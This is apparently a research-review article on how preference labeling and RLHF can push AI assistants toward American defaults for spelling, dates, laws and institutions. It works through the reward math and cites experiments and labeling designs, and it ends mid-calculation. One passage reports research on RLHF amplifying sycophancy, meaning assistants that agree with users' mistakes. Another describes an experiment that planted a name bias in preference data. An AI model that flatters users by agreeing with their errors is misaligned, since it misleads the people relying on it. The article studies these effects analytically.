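A labeler that favors English doesn't necessarily favor American content. An English answer may describe Indian law, and a Spanish answer may describe American law. Suppose someone asks how to file a tax return without naming a country, and two labelers score four equally well-written answers:

| Answer | Score from a labeler that favors English | Score from a labeler that favors American rules |
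|---|---|---|
| English, American rules | 2 | 2 |
| English, Mexican rules | 2 | 1 |
| Spanish, American rules | 1 | 2 |
| Spanish, Mexican rules | 1 | 1 |

Both labelers prefer the English answer about American rules to the Spanish answer about Mexican rules by one point, so a test can distinguish the labelers only if it also includes the other two answers.

The difference between preferring English and preferring American rules matters most when both candidates are in English, as they usually are when the prompt is. Of the two preferences, only the one for American rules can then affect the label. In Spanish, a labeler with no preference for English could still reward American answers, which models sometimes give to non-English questions.

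Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed content and language separately. In answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, they altered either a central cultural fact or a surface feature, such as the language or wording. The strongest of five reward models reacted most to the altered facts, while the other four reacted more to surface changes. A weak reward model may therefore respond to an answer's language but fail to detect that it describes the wrong country's customs. But the original answers named the culture they described, so the experiment doesn't show which country a reward model assumes when none is named.

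## Whether a labeler's preference reaches the trained model

A labeler's preference for American answers matters to users only if training passes it on to the assistant. In theory, training can amplify even a slight preference until the assistant gives almost only American answers. In experiments, preferences for some features of answers have grown this way, but others have not.

### From 60% of labels to 98% of answers

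Suppose a prompt has one American and one British answer that are equally good in every other way, and a labeler picks the American one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the score gap:

r(American) − r(British) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Some developers use the scores for best-of-N selection, in which they draw several answers from the assistant and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.41 has the same effect as a gap of 4. Whenever the candidates include an American answer, the developer keeps an American answer. If half of the assistant's answers are American and the developer draws four, the one kept is American in 94% of cases (1 − 0.5⁴).

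Others train the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If λ is the weight of the penalty (the inverse of β in Christian and colleagues' formula), the ideal result for the two answers is:

new odds of American = old odds × exp(0.41 / λ) = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/λ)

Suppose labelers prefer the American answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and the model starts out giving it half the time, which is odds of 1. Training multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 raised to the power of one over the penalty weight. With a weight of 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained assistant gives the American answer 98% of the time. It would match the labelers' 60% only with a weight of 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule for both reinforcement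 learning and DPO. It reports that developers typically choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so 0.1 is at the end of that range where this effect is weakest.

The starting point matters as well. The table shows the share of American answers after ideal training with a weight of 0.1.

| Labels that favor the American answer | Start at 10% American | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 2% | 14% |
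| 51% | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 55% | 45% | 88% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

The first row shows that the same process could remove a US default if labelers leaned slightly toward British answers. But an assistant that always gives the American answer would stay at 100% in every row, because the process multiplies the odds of a British answer, and those odds start at zero.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The reward model has to reproduce the labelers' choices exactly, which in principle takes unlimited data, and training has to continue until it reaches the ideal policy. The labels also have to cover this kind of prompt.

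These calculations also assume that the answers are equal in quality, which matters much more for best-of-N than for penalized training. Suppose a developer draws one American and one British answer, and the difference in their quality scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. A bonus of 0.41 for the American answer then changes the result only when the scores are close, and the American answer wins about 58% of the time. In ideal penalized training, the odds of an American answer still grow 58-fold as long as quality varies equally among American and British answers.

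Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the same chain from labels to scores to behavior for assistants that agree with users' mistakes. They prove that under light training, the direction of change depends on the average log-odds in mixed pairs, which can differ from the overall win rate. Imagine that an American answer beats each of nine ordinary British answers 60% of the time but loses 99% of the time to an outstanding tenth. It wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative:

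[9 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + ln(0.01 / 0.99)] / 10 ≈ −0.09

If the ten British answers are equally common, training would move the assistant toward British answers. An audit that reports only the American win rate could therefore lead readers to predict the wrong direction for the change.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether score gaps predict behavior. For questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The same procedure would work for American and British answers, although it tests selection rather than training.

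### Planted names and real formatting preferences

The closest experiment to a test of locale markers is in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), which ended every answer in a preference dataset with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on pairs of answers, with a planted bias toward women's names and names associated with Black Americans. Before preference training, the assistants signed with each group of names about half the time.

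When the pairs differed only in the name, names associated with Black Americans won about 67% of the votes. After DPO, assistants with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters both signed with such names about 99% of the time, much as the derivation predicts. The two assistants used women's names in 96% and 97% of signatures.

A signature is an unusually easy marker to learn because it appears in the same place in every answer. Only some answers contain "colour" or "color", and far fewer mention a tax agency. The experiment shows that a preference for a small marker can grow this much, but a preference for American conventions may well grow less.

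The results were different for preferences that people actually held. Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. The annotators preferred longer answers about 73% of the time, and answers with Markdown formatting about as often. DPO lengthened the smaller assistant's answers by 96 tokens, from a baseline of 289. But the share of its answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, a change within the margin of error, and the larger assistant's share barely moved.

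The measure of formatting adjusts for length, so it excludes any Markdown that came with the longer answers. The assistants had also learned something about formatting that did not appear in their answers. The preferences implied by their probabilities matched the annotators' votes better when the two answers differed in formatting than when they did not. Still, two preferences of the same strength in the labels had very different effects on the answers. A developer who found that a labeler prefers American answers 60% of the time could not tell from that figure alone how far the assistant would shift.

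Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone cannot distinguish a feature that makes answers better from a bias that all the annotators share. Their correction gives the shared bias its own parameter and removed 81% to 95% of the shift toward the planted names. But it works only for features that the developer specifies in advance, and the developer also has to decide how often the trained assistant should show them. For locale, the developer would have to choose the right share of American answers, which can't be determined from the labels of a biased group of annotators.

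### The Starling reward model and its assistant

An early case showed that a reward model can have a strong preference that the assistant trained with it does not pick up. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied Starling, an open assistant from 2023, and the reward model used to train it. GPT-4 produced the preference labels, which are part of Nectar, one of the mostly American datasets in Nayeem and Rafiei's audit.

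Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?" They wrote a template answer for each question, filled in the names of 181 countries, and ranked the countries by the reward model's scores. For negative questions, such as which country people never want to visit, they reversed the ranking. They compared the average ranks with Gallup surveys of how favorably Americans viewed about 20 countries. The rank correlation was 0.926 with the 2017 survey and 0.849 with the 2023 survey. Of the 181 countries, only Morocco ranked above the United States.

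The reward model's ranking of countries did not carry over to the assistant. Ryan and colleagues also ranked the countries by the probability the assistant assigned to each completed answer. This ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's but closely matched those of other assistants built on the same base model, Mistral 7B. The researchers' explanation is that preference training included no opinion questions about countries, so the reward model could not influence how the assistant answered them.

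This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by adding such questions. Light training or a strong penalty could also have left the assistant's opinions unchanged. The comparison used the probabilities of prewritten sentences, and the assistant's own answers might have shown a different pattern. Liking a country also differs from assuming that the user lives there. A labeler could rank Canada above the United States and still mark "5 April" wrong as the date the tax year ends.

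If the explanation is right, a labeler preference for US spelling or units is still likely to reach the trained model, because both come up in many ordinary requests. Preferences on rare topics, such as the rules for registering a boat, may have less effect. An assistant's answers on those topics would then depend mainly on its earlier training data, which is also mostly American.

The same study found that most of the gap between kinds of English appeared before preference training. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word and the other guesses it, and asked the models to name the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Base models did about equally badly on all three groups, with Llama 2 getting around 5% right and Mistral around 8%. Supervised tuning, which trains a model on example answers, raised accuracy most for American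 players. The table shows the gains in percentage points for two models built on Mistral.

| Model after supervised tuning | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Preference training then changed much less. It significantly improved American English results in Zephyr, which started from Mistral SFT, but made no significant difference in Starling, which started from OpenChat. Across the whole process, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. The test measured comprehension, not which country a model assumes, but it shows how a developer could blame preference labels for a gap that example answers had already created.

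### Longer lists and the "alignment tax"

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models on LocQA, their set of questions whose answers vary by country. To help the base models answer in the right format, they preceded each test question with three questions that have universal answers, such as "What is 2+2?" In every model family, the instruction-tuned versions had a higher global score, the study's measure of American bias in replies to non-English questions. They call this trade-off, in which models become better assistants but also more American, a "Cultural Alignment Tax".

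The regional score, which compares countries that share a language, tended to move the other way, with models usually representing those countries more evenly after tuning. English counts only toward the regional score, so the study's evidence for an alignment tax comes entirely from other languages.

Tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the models whose lists grew most had the largest increases in American bias (r = 0.95). The link with more even treatment of countries was weaker and could be due to chance (r = 0.47, p = 0.146). Since the global score counts any reply that includes the American answer, longer lists can raise it without displacing a single local answer. Here is an invented example with 100 questions in Japanese:

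| Reply | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese answer only | 90 | 60 |
| Japanese and American answers | 0 | 38 |
| American answer only | 10 | 2 |
| All replies with the American answer | 10 | 40 |

The score would rise by 30 points even though the number of users who got only an American answer fell from ten to two. Mor-Lan and colleagues partly accept this point, since they conclude that tuning reduces the erasure of local norms, but they object that models pick the United States as the extra example.

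That objection is reasonable, but the scoring cannot fully support it. The AI judge looked only for the American answer and answers from countries where the question's language is spoken. If a reply in Japanese listed the rules in Japan, France, Brazil and the United States, the judge would record only Japan and the United States. For languages with one country in LocQA, the American answer is the only foreign one the judge can record. If these added American answers count toward the length of a list, part of the 0.95 correlation is built into the measure.

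Tuning may also raise the score by making models more willing to answer. Among tuned models, those that gave a concrete answer more often had higher global scores (r = 0.80). The ranking check that excluded replies without a known answer covered only tuned models. If base models gave more of these replies, some of the increase after tuning reflects better answering.

"Tax" therefore fits the unwanted American answers, but the comparison doesn't show that tuning replaces local answers with American ones. Counting replacements separately before and after tuning would show whether it does. Labels that reward only thoroughness could add more unwanted American answers, because they would favor lists and the assistant would fill them with the countries it knows best.

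### Why released models cannot isolate the labels

LocQA's comparison, like the earlier spelling comparison between base and further-trained models, combines the effects of example answers and preference labels. Ryan and colleagues could compare some models at an intermediate stage, but Meta never released that stage of Llama 2 Chat. They found that all the assistants they tested moved closer to American survey opinions relative to those of Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not significantly relative to those of Germany or Australia. Their comparison of released models cannot show which individual training choice caused this.

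Even when every stage is available, the last step introduces new prompts, new candidate answers and a different training method along with the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers have to train the same model twice on the same pairs and change only which answer in each pair is labeled better.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how training changed models' opinions on topics such as immigration and climate change. The researchers first followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through ordinary training. Supervised tuning on one set of conversations raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of that stage. Training on two popular preference datasets then had much less effect. The researchers call these later changes minimal, although two training methods raised support for action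 on climate change by 20 and 27 points. They attribute the smaller effect to pairs in which both answers take nearly the same position. This explanation fits the theory, because a pair can teach a preference between positions only if its answers take different ones.

In one study, researchers had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts to create a clear contrast. They trained one copy of each model with the supportive answers labeled as better and another with the labels reversed. The effect depended heavily on the training method. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the assistant on a reward model's scores, a Llama model's support for immigration changed by 0 points in one condition and −2 in the other. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the labels, support rose by 53 points when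 the labels favored immigration. When the labels favored opposition, the model moved only partway toward opposing it.

In the ideal case, PPO and DPO lead to the same policy, so a difference this large means that at least one of them stopped well short of that policy. This is direct evidence against treating the 98% figure as a forecast. The partial shift under DPO also suggests that labels favoring British answers may only partly reverse an assistant's American lean, while a modest push toward American answers may strengthen it.

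Other experiments have changed who supplies the labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on a shared pool of answers, then trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings led to answers that scored 4.9 points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings led to answers that scored 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Training on ratings of one trait, toxicity or emotional awareness, had no significant effect on the other. The training experiments did not compare raters by country,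 which would have been the most relevant comparison for locale.

An AI labeler's preference can also carry over to the trained model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers labeled the same answers twice, once with GPT-4o as the judge and once with a simple rule that the larger model's answer is better. The assistant trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because AI judges tend to favor length. But a labeler's preference does not always carry over, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this depends on whether the preference shows up in the scores of the answers used for training.

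No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the country that the labels favor, and Ferrara and colleagues list language varieties among the features still to be tested. Such an experiment could use a few thousand prompts that name no country, each with an American and a British answer of equal quality. Researchers would train copies of one assistant on the same pairs, with American answers winning 40%, 50% or 60% of the labels, and then count how often each copy gives American or British answers to new prompts. The copy trained with the 50% split would show how much training changes the answers when the labels favor neither country. Testing spelling, units and institutions separately would show whether a preference learned from the units in recipes also affects which country's institutions appear in answers about taxes.

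## Ways of labeling prompts that leave the country open

Developers can change how they label prompts that name no country. For example, the prompt "When does the tax year end?" might have two candidate answers, the American "December 31" and the British "5 April". The table shows six options for labeling such a prompt. No published study appears to have compared them on prompts like this one, so the evidence for each comes from related tasks.

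| Option | What the labeler sees | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| State a country | Both dates and a line such as "The user lives in Britain" | "5 April" wins |
| Reward a question | "December 31" and "Which country do you mean?" | The question wins |
| Reward stated scope | "December 31" and "December 31 in the United States, 5 April in Britain" | The answer that names the countries wins |
| Record a tie | Both dates and instructions that allow a tie | Neither wins |
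| Use raters in several countries | Both dates, which each rater judges as a local user | "December 31" wins in Ohio and "5 April" in Leeds |
| Condition the reward model on country | Both dates and a field with the user's country | One label per country, stored with that field |

Whichever option developers choose, labelers need the whole conversation, because a user who mentioned HMRC three messages earlier has already indicated the UK. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared AI answers to the same message with and without the earlier conversation. Removing the earlier conversation materially changed the answer in 44.7% of cases, according to an AI judge.

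### Stating a country before judging

Malaviya and colleagues tested a broader version of this option on 1,881 underspecified queries. Language models wrote follow-up questions an assistant might ask and plausible answers to them. The researchers then picked one consistent set of answers for each query and showed the judges about nine question-and-answer pairs, on matters such as budget, expertise and location. For the tax-year prompt, one pair might be "Which country's rules do you need?" and "Britain's".

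This context made AI judges agree more often. When they compared answers that models had written without the context, the share of judgments that matched the majority rose for all three pairs of models, from 68% to 78%, from 64% to 75% and from 73% to 81%. People's agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, which could be due to chance. But agreement is a poor test for country defaults, because judges that all assume the United States would agree perfectly on "December 31".

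The context also changed which model won. The next table gives the percentage of queries each model won, and the rest were ties. The models wrote all these answers without seeing the context.

| Models compared | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
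| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

The AI judges reversed their preference in two comparisons and moved from an even split to a clear preference in the third, while people favored the same model each time. AI labels can therefore depend heavily on what the judge knows about the user, but the results don't show that the new labels are better. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check each stated requirement, which magnifies small differences between answers. The study also can't show what a single line about the user's country would do.

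An AI judge rated GPT-4o's default answers as more relevant to people in Western cultures and to people with higher incomes. Its ratings correlated moderately with human ratings for culture (0.53) and weakly for income (0.28), but each figure is based on only 25 queries. "Western" includes Britain, so this is not evidence of a specifically American default.

No direct replication appears to exist. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) later tested safety judgments and found that context consistently helped AI judges on one dataset but had no significant effect on a multilingual one.

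Stating a country can backfire if the developer shows it to the labeler but leaves it out of the training data. Suppose the stated user is American for 70% of the labels and British for 30%, but the developer stores only the prompt and the answers. "December 31" then wins 70% of the time for no visible reason. Under the ideal training described earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1, an assistant that started with even odds would end up favoring the American date by about 4,800 to 1, or (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰. Storing the country with the prompt avoids this, but the assistant then learns from those labels to follow a stated country, not what to do when there is none.

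Software can also supply a country that nobody chose. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer reported that OpenAI's web search tool gives the model an American location when the application sets none. A reply advised developers to set the location, which doesn't help those who don't know where their users are. If the report is right, an AI judge that used this tool to check tax dates could grade answers as if the user were American.

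### Asking which country the user means

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told assistants to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a similar guideline, under which assistants should also state their assumptions.

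Models seldom ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they often recognize an ambiguous question but answer as if it were clear, and it faults current reward signals. Labelers who compare single replies may contribute, because "December 31" looks like a more complete answer to a tax question than "Which country do you mean?"

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes an earlier training method that avoids this by simulating the rest of the conversation. The method scores a clarifying question by the accuracy of the final answer, then trains the model with DPO. For the tax-year prompt, simulated users in Ohio and Leeds could both get the right date after a clarifying question, while an immediate "December 31" would be right only for the user in Ohio.

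Another approach, used in *When and What to Ask* (2026), is to set the rewards by hand for queries that lack necessary information. An assistant loses 2 points if it answers too early and 0.8 if its question doesn't address the missing information. It gains 0.8 if the question covers part of that information and 1 if it covers everything. If only the country is missing, "Which country do you mean?" would gain 1 point and "How much do you earn?" would lose 0.8.

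Developers also have to keep the assistant from asking too many questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) found that on one set of questions, a model that relied on prompting alone overused both clarifying questions and multiple answers. After training with explicit penalties for both, it answered directly more often, and a larger share of its clarifying questions were about ambiguous queries. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguity, penalizes wrong assumptions as well as repeated or irrelevant questions. The penalty for irrelevant questions starts low and grows as the user reveals more.

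The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives a bonus for asking a clarifying question only when the query is ambiguous. Someone has to mark which queries are ambiguous, and a labeler that assumes the user is in the United States may not notice that the tax-year prompt is ambiguous.

Simple checks on the wording of a clarifying question can also fail. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), on questions about images, bases part of the reward for clarifying questions on keywords such as "country" or "law" and phrases such as "which kind". "Which kind of law interests you?" would seem to pass both checks without asking where the user lives.

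Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the user's location when a question about public rules leaves it out. They acknowledge that frequent questions slow the conversation. These questions may also be an extra burden for newcomers, international students and multilingual users who don't yet know the official terms.

### Answers that state their scope

If an assistant has to answer before it is told the location, Wang and Suresh suggest a brief answer that covers several countries. An answer based on one country's rules should name that country at the beginning.

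These designs put different burdens on users. A reader in Leeds who sees "In the United States, the tax year ends on December 31 for most people" can tell that the answer is for someone else, but has to ask again. An answer with both the American and British dates helps that reader at once, but gives someone in Delhi two dates that don't apply. Longer lists serve more people but are harder to read. Wang and Suresh have not tested any of these designs. They call for studies of whether such answers help users notice that a rule comes from the wrong country.

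If a labeling rule always prefers answers that state which country they cover, an assistant can satisfy it by putting "In the United States" before every answer. That would make the American default easier to notice but wouldn't change it. To change which countries appear, the developer would also need pairs in which an answer covering several countries is preferred to one covering only the United States. The data should also include prompts whose answer is the same everywhere, with labels that prefer responses without needless warnings about countries.

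### Recording a tie

A tie is an accurate label if neither date is better without more information, but it may have no effect on training. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on cultural norms and excluded ties from its training pairs. The LLM-jp-4 rule requiring a 2-point gap also discards ties.

Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each answer. If d is the difference between the two scores, the quantity to minimize for that pair is:

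loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest at d = 0, so these ties train the reward model to score the two dates equally, which would counteract a bonus for American answers. But equal scores leave the odds of each answer unchanged, so an assistant that gave the American date 90% of the time before ideal training would still do so afterward. A tie also doesn't record that a third reply, such as a question or an answer with both dates, would have been better.

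AI judges may rarely declare a tie if they have other details about the user. In Malaviya and colleagues' tests, context reduced the AI judges' tie rate from 6–8% to less than 1%. People declared more ties with context in two of the three comparisons.

### Raters in several countries

Google has an established way to handle web searches that name no country. More than 10,000 people around the world rate its results, using their judgment "to represent their locale". According to a copy of its *Search quality rater guidelines* (2022), raters see a map of the user's location, which may be precise, approximate or missing. In one example from these guidelines, a user in Kansas searches for the minimum wage, and the rater must check that the figure is right for that state. A later edition (Google, 2024) also has a section on rating English results in non-English locales.

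The minimum-wage query poses nearly the same problem as the tax-year prompt, although these ratings are not preference labels for an assistant. Comparable public instructions for labeling assistants' answers are hard to find.

Local raters won't help much if the developer pools their labels. With seven raters in the United States and three in Britain, raters again prefer "December 31" 70% of the time. Equal numbers would produce an even split, which may not match where the users live. The developer therefore has to choose the mix of countries deliberately or store each rater's country with the label. Raters also don't always know their own country's rules. A rater in Leeds will recognize "colour" but may have to look up the dates of the tax year.

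### Reward models that use the country

A reward model conditioned on country gives each answer a score for a particular country c:

P(A preferred to B | country c) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c))

"December 31" can then score higher for American users and "5 April" for British ones. But the model needs a value for c, the country, whenever it scores an answer. If the developer fills in the United States when the country is unknown, the model will again favor American answers by default.

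Three groups trained reward models to take account of culture: Zhang, Chen and colleagues; Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*; and Yuan and colleagues. Only Yuan and colleagues' model receives the culture as input. Oh and colleagues trained a separate model for each country, so a developer has to know the user's country to pick the right one. The table gives one main result from each group, but the scales are not comparable.

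| Project | How the model gets the country or culture | Test | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Infers it from the prompt's language and content | Pick the best of four answers in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Oh and colleagues | Has a separate model for each country | Predict the choices of raters in seven countries | 62.1% | 63.4% |
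| Yuan and colleagues | Receives the culture as input | Choose among 16 answers about social situations | 56.9 | 60.2 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an AI judge to write criteria suited to the culture before choosing an answer. The baseline in the table is the same 7-billion-parameter model without this training. Another training method reached 75.5% with the same data, so most of the gain may come from the data. The full test set covers ten languages but treats American and British culture as one "English" group, so it can't be used to test whether a judge distinguishes the two. A short English prompt about the tax year also gives the judge no clue to the country.

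Removing the culture's name from an answer was one of the surface changes that changed the scores the weaker reward models gave in tests. Such a model might reward an answer for beginning "In Britain" regardless of the date that followed.

Oh and colleagues used PRISM, a set of ratings of AI answers by people from many countries. They left out the United States and Britain because they treated those as majority views, and trained models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. All the conversations were in English and many were about controversial topics, so this is mainly a test of opinions and style.

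Their method starts with a general reward model and mostly keeps the pairs on which it disagrees with a country's raters. It then gives less weight to pairs where the disagreement is large:

weight = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

Here the scores come from the general model, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.82 if the general model scores the raters' choice 0.2 points lower than the other answer, but only 0.14 if the gap is 2 points. Oh and colleagues reduce the weight because strong disagreement may reflect an error or an extreme view. For the tax-year prompt, the rule could discount the labels that matter most. If the general model scored "December 31" much higher than the British answer, a correct British label would get very little weight.

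The gain was also small. Ordinary training on each country's ratings scored 62.1%, and the new method added 1.3 points on average. The difference was 0.3 points for Australia, and the new method was slightly worse for New Zealand. With Tülu 3, a stronger starting model, the best version scored 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. Similarity to national survey answers rose much more, from 83% to 90%, but Oh and colleagues reported this average only for four countries where the method had already done well on PRISM.

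Yuan and colleagues gave their reward model the culture and had it infer the relevant norm. They built 4,192 social situations from 19 cultures, and an AI judge that was given the norm scored the candidate answers. In one German example, coworkers give someone a farewell present, and the appropriate response is to open it in front of them. General reward models gave a higher score to a polite answer that suggested opening it later in private.

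The scores in the table come from CultureForest, a separate test set that some of the same researchers helped build. The 4-billion-parameter CRISP model selected answers that averaged 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random selection. All seven general reward models, including one with 70 billion parameters, did worse than random. On the project's own test, CRISP's lead over the best general model was smaller, at 3.92 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, even though the AI judge used in that test had also scored the training data. These results are the best evidence here that a reward model can use a stated culture, though they concern manners and customs rather than dates, units or laws.

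### Rewarding dialect features

Developers who want British answers might reward features such as "colour" and "£". In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They trained a classifier to detect features of each variety, such as Northern British "me" for "my". These features made up 80% of the reward, and preserving the meaning of a reference answer made up the other 20%.

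They compared three training methods. GRPO and GSPO both sample several answers to a prompt and reinforce those with above-average rewards. DPO was trained on pairs in which a dialect version was preferred to the original standard English. GRPO raised the classifier's count of dialect features the most. But when people compared answers from all three methods and chose the most dialectal, GRPO came last for every variety. DPO received about half the votes for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO narrowly led for Australian English.

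The raters judged which answer was most dialectal, not which they would rather receive. There were only two raters per variety, all the answers came from versions of one Llama model, and agreement on Australian English was close to chance. Still, a separate language analysis also found fewer visible dialect markers in GRPO's answers for two of the three model families. Painter and colleagues suggest that the classifier's feature list is partly responsible, because it records which grammatical forms occur in a variety, not which ones make a text recognizable. A model rewarded for British markers could fail in a similar way, by adding "colour" and "whilst" to an answer that still gives December 31 as the end of the tax year.

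## Reasonable default or erasure of users elsewhere

Every labeling option above takes up the user's time, makes the answer longer, or requires the developer to find raters abroad. These burdens are justified only if assuming the United States does real harm, which depends on how many of the people who leave out their country live elsewhere and how badly a wrong guess affects them.

### The case for assuming the United States

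An answer has to use some convention. A letter shouldn't alternate between "color" and "colour", and a sample invoice needs a currency. A consistent default is also useful because users who know it can override it with two words, such as "in Britain". American forms work well as the default because most readers of English have met them in software, films and websites, so hardly anyone in Leeds or Lagos will misread "color".

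Clarifying questions also take time. If reading and answering one takes 20 seconds, asking a thousand users takes more than five and a half hours of their time, and the Americans among them gain nothing from it. An assistant that skips the question has to guess, and the obvious guess is the most likely country, which is the United States on the services with published figures.

The assistant may also be most accurate about American rules. If a model was trained on a great deal of text about the IRS and almost none about Zambia's tax agency, its Zambian answer could be wrong even for Zambians, while its American answer is at least right for Americans.

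For spelling, this case is hard to beat. Whether it extends to units and laws depends on numbers that developers only partly publish.

### Where assistant users live

Americans are the largest national group of users, but they are a clear minority on the services with exact figures. Anthropic, which develops Claude, attributed 21.6% of Claude use to the United States in 2025. India came second, and Anthropic put its share at 5.8% in November of that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. That was about 12.5% of the worldwide total of roughly 800 million. Only the United States was a larger market, so its share must have been higher.

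*Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI models that search the web, located 11,650 users by their IP addresses. Of these users, 18.7% were in the United States, 9.9% in Russia, 5.9% in Germany and 5.5% in China.

Ranking countries by use per person instead of total use can put a small country far above a large one. The map on OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks them by messages per person. Danes use Claude at about twice the rate that Denmark's working-age population would predict, according to Anthropic (2026), but Denmark is not among the five countries with the most total use.

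### From all users to English prompts that name no country

A labeler that guesses the user's country needs a narrower figure than any of these. Among English prompts that leave out the country and whose best answer depends on it, what share comes from the United States? Americans write mostly in English, so their share of English prompts is larger than their share of all prompts:

US share of English prompts = (US share of all prompts × share of American prompts in English) / (share of all prompts in English)

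In *Search Arena*, 56.4% of prompts were in English. If American users sent as many prompts each as other users did, and wrote all of them in English, they sent 18.7 / 56.4, or about 33%, of the English prompts. If they sent twice as many each, the figure rises to 56%. Anthropic's 21.6% is a share of use rather than of users, so the same calculation needs no assumption about how much each American uses Claude, but it still needs one about the share of conversations in English. If that share were 60%, Americans would account for at most 36% of English conversations.

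Many of the other English prompts probably come from countries where most people grow up speaking another language. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, up to February 2026. When users asked ChatGPT to do a task, 89% of conversations in India were in English, 96% in Nigeria and 87% in Pakistan. When they mainly shared feelings or reflections, the shares were 69%, 85% and 74%. Brazilians mostly wrote in Portuguese.

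The participants were online gig workers who chose to share their data for pay, so they don't represent their countries. The language-detection software also struggles with Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters. Even if its errors were large, English would still be the main language of this group's ChatGPT use in three of the four countries. The conversations were often about subjects that depend on local conditions. Money and earning made up 17.7% of Indian conversations, and health was the largest single topic there.

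In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) found a similar pattern among 54,841 users of Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who wrote mostly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, the reverse was generally true. One likely reason is that models handled many Asian and African languages badly. On a multilingual test, average accuracy was 65% for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41% for African ones.

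Early users may also have been better educated than their neighbors, which would produce the same pattern. Models have also improved since 2024. Daepp and Slaughter's data show why English is a poor clue to where someone lives, but they can't show how many prompts each country sends, because the sample was capped at 250 users per country.

Leaving out the country is a clue in the other direction. Americans may rarely need to name theirs, while people elsewhere learn to add "UK" or "in India". One Indian user in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data asked whether an age gap in a relationship was acceptable in India. Suppose Americans send a third of English prompts and omit their country 90% of the time, while everyone else omits it 60% of the time. Americans then send 43% of the prompts that name no country:

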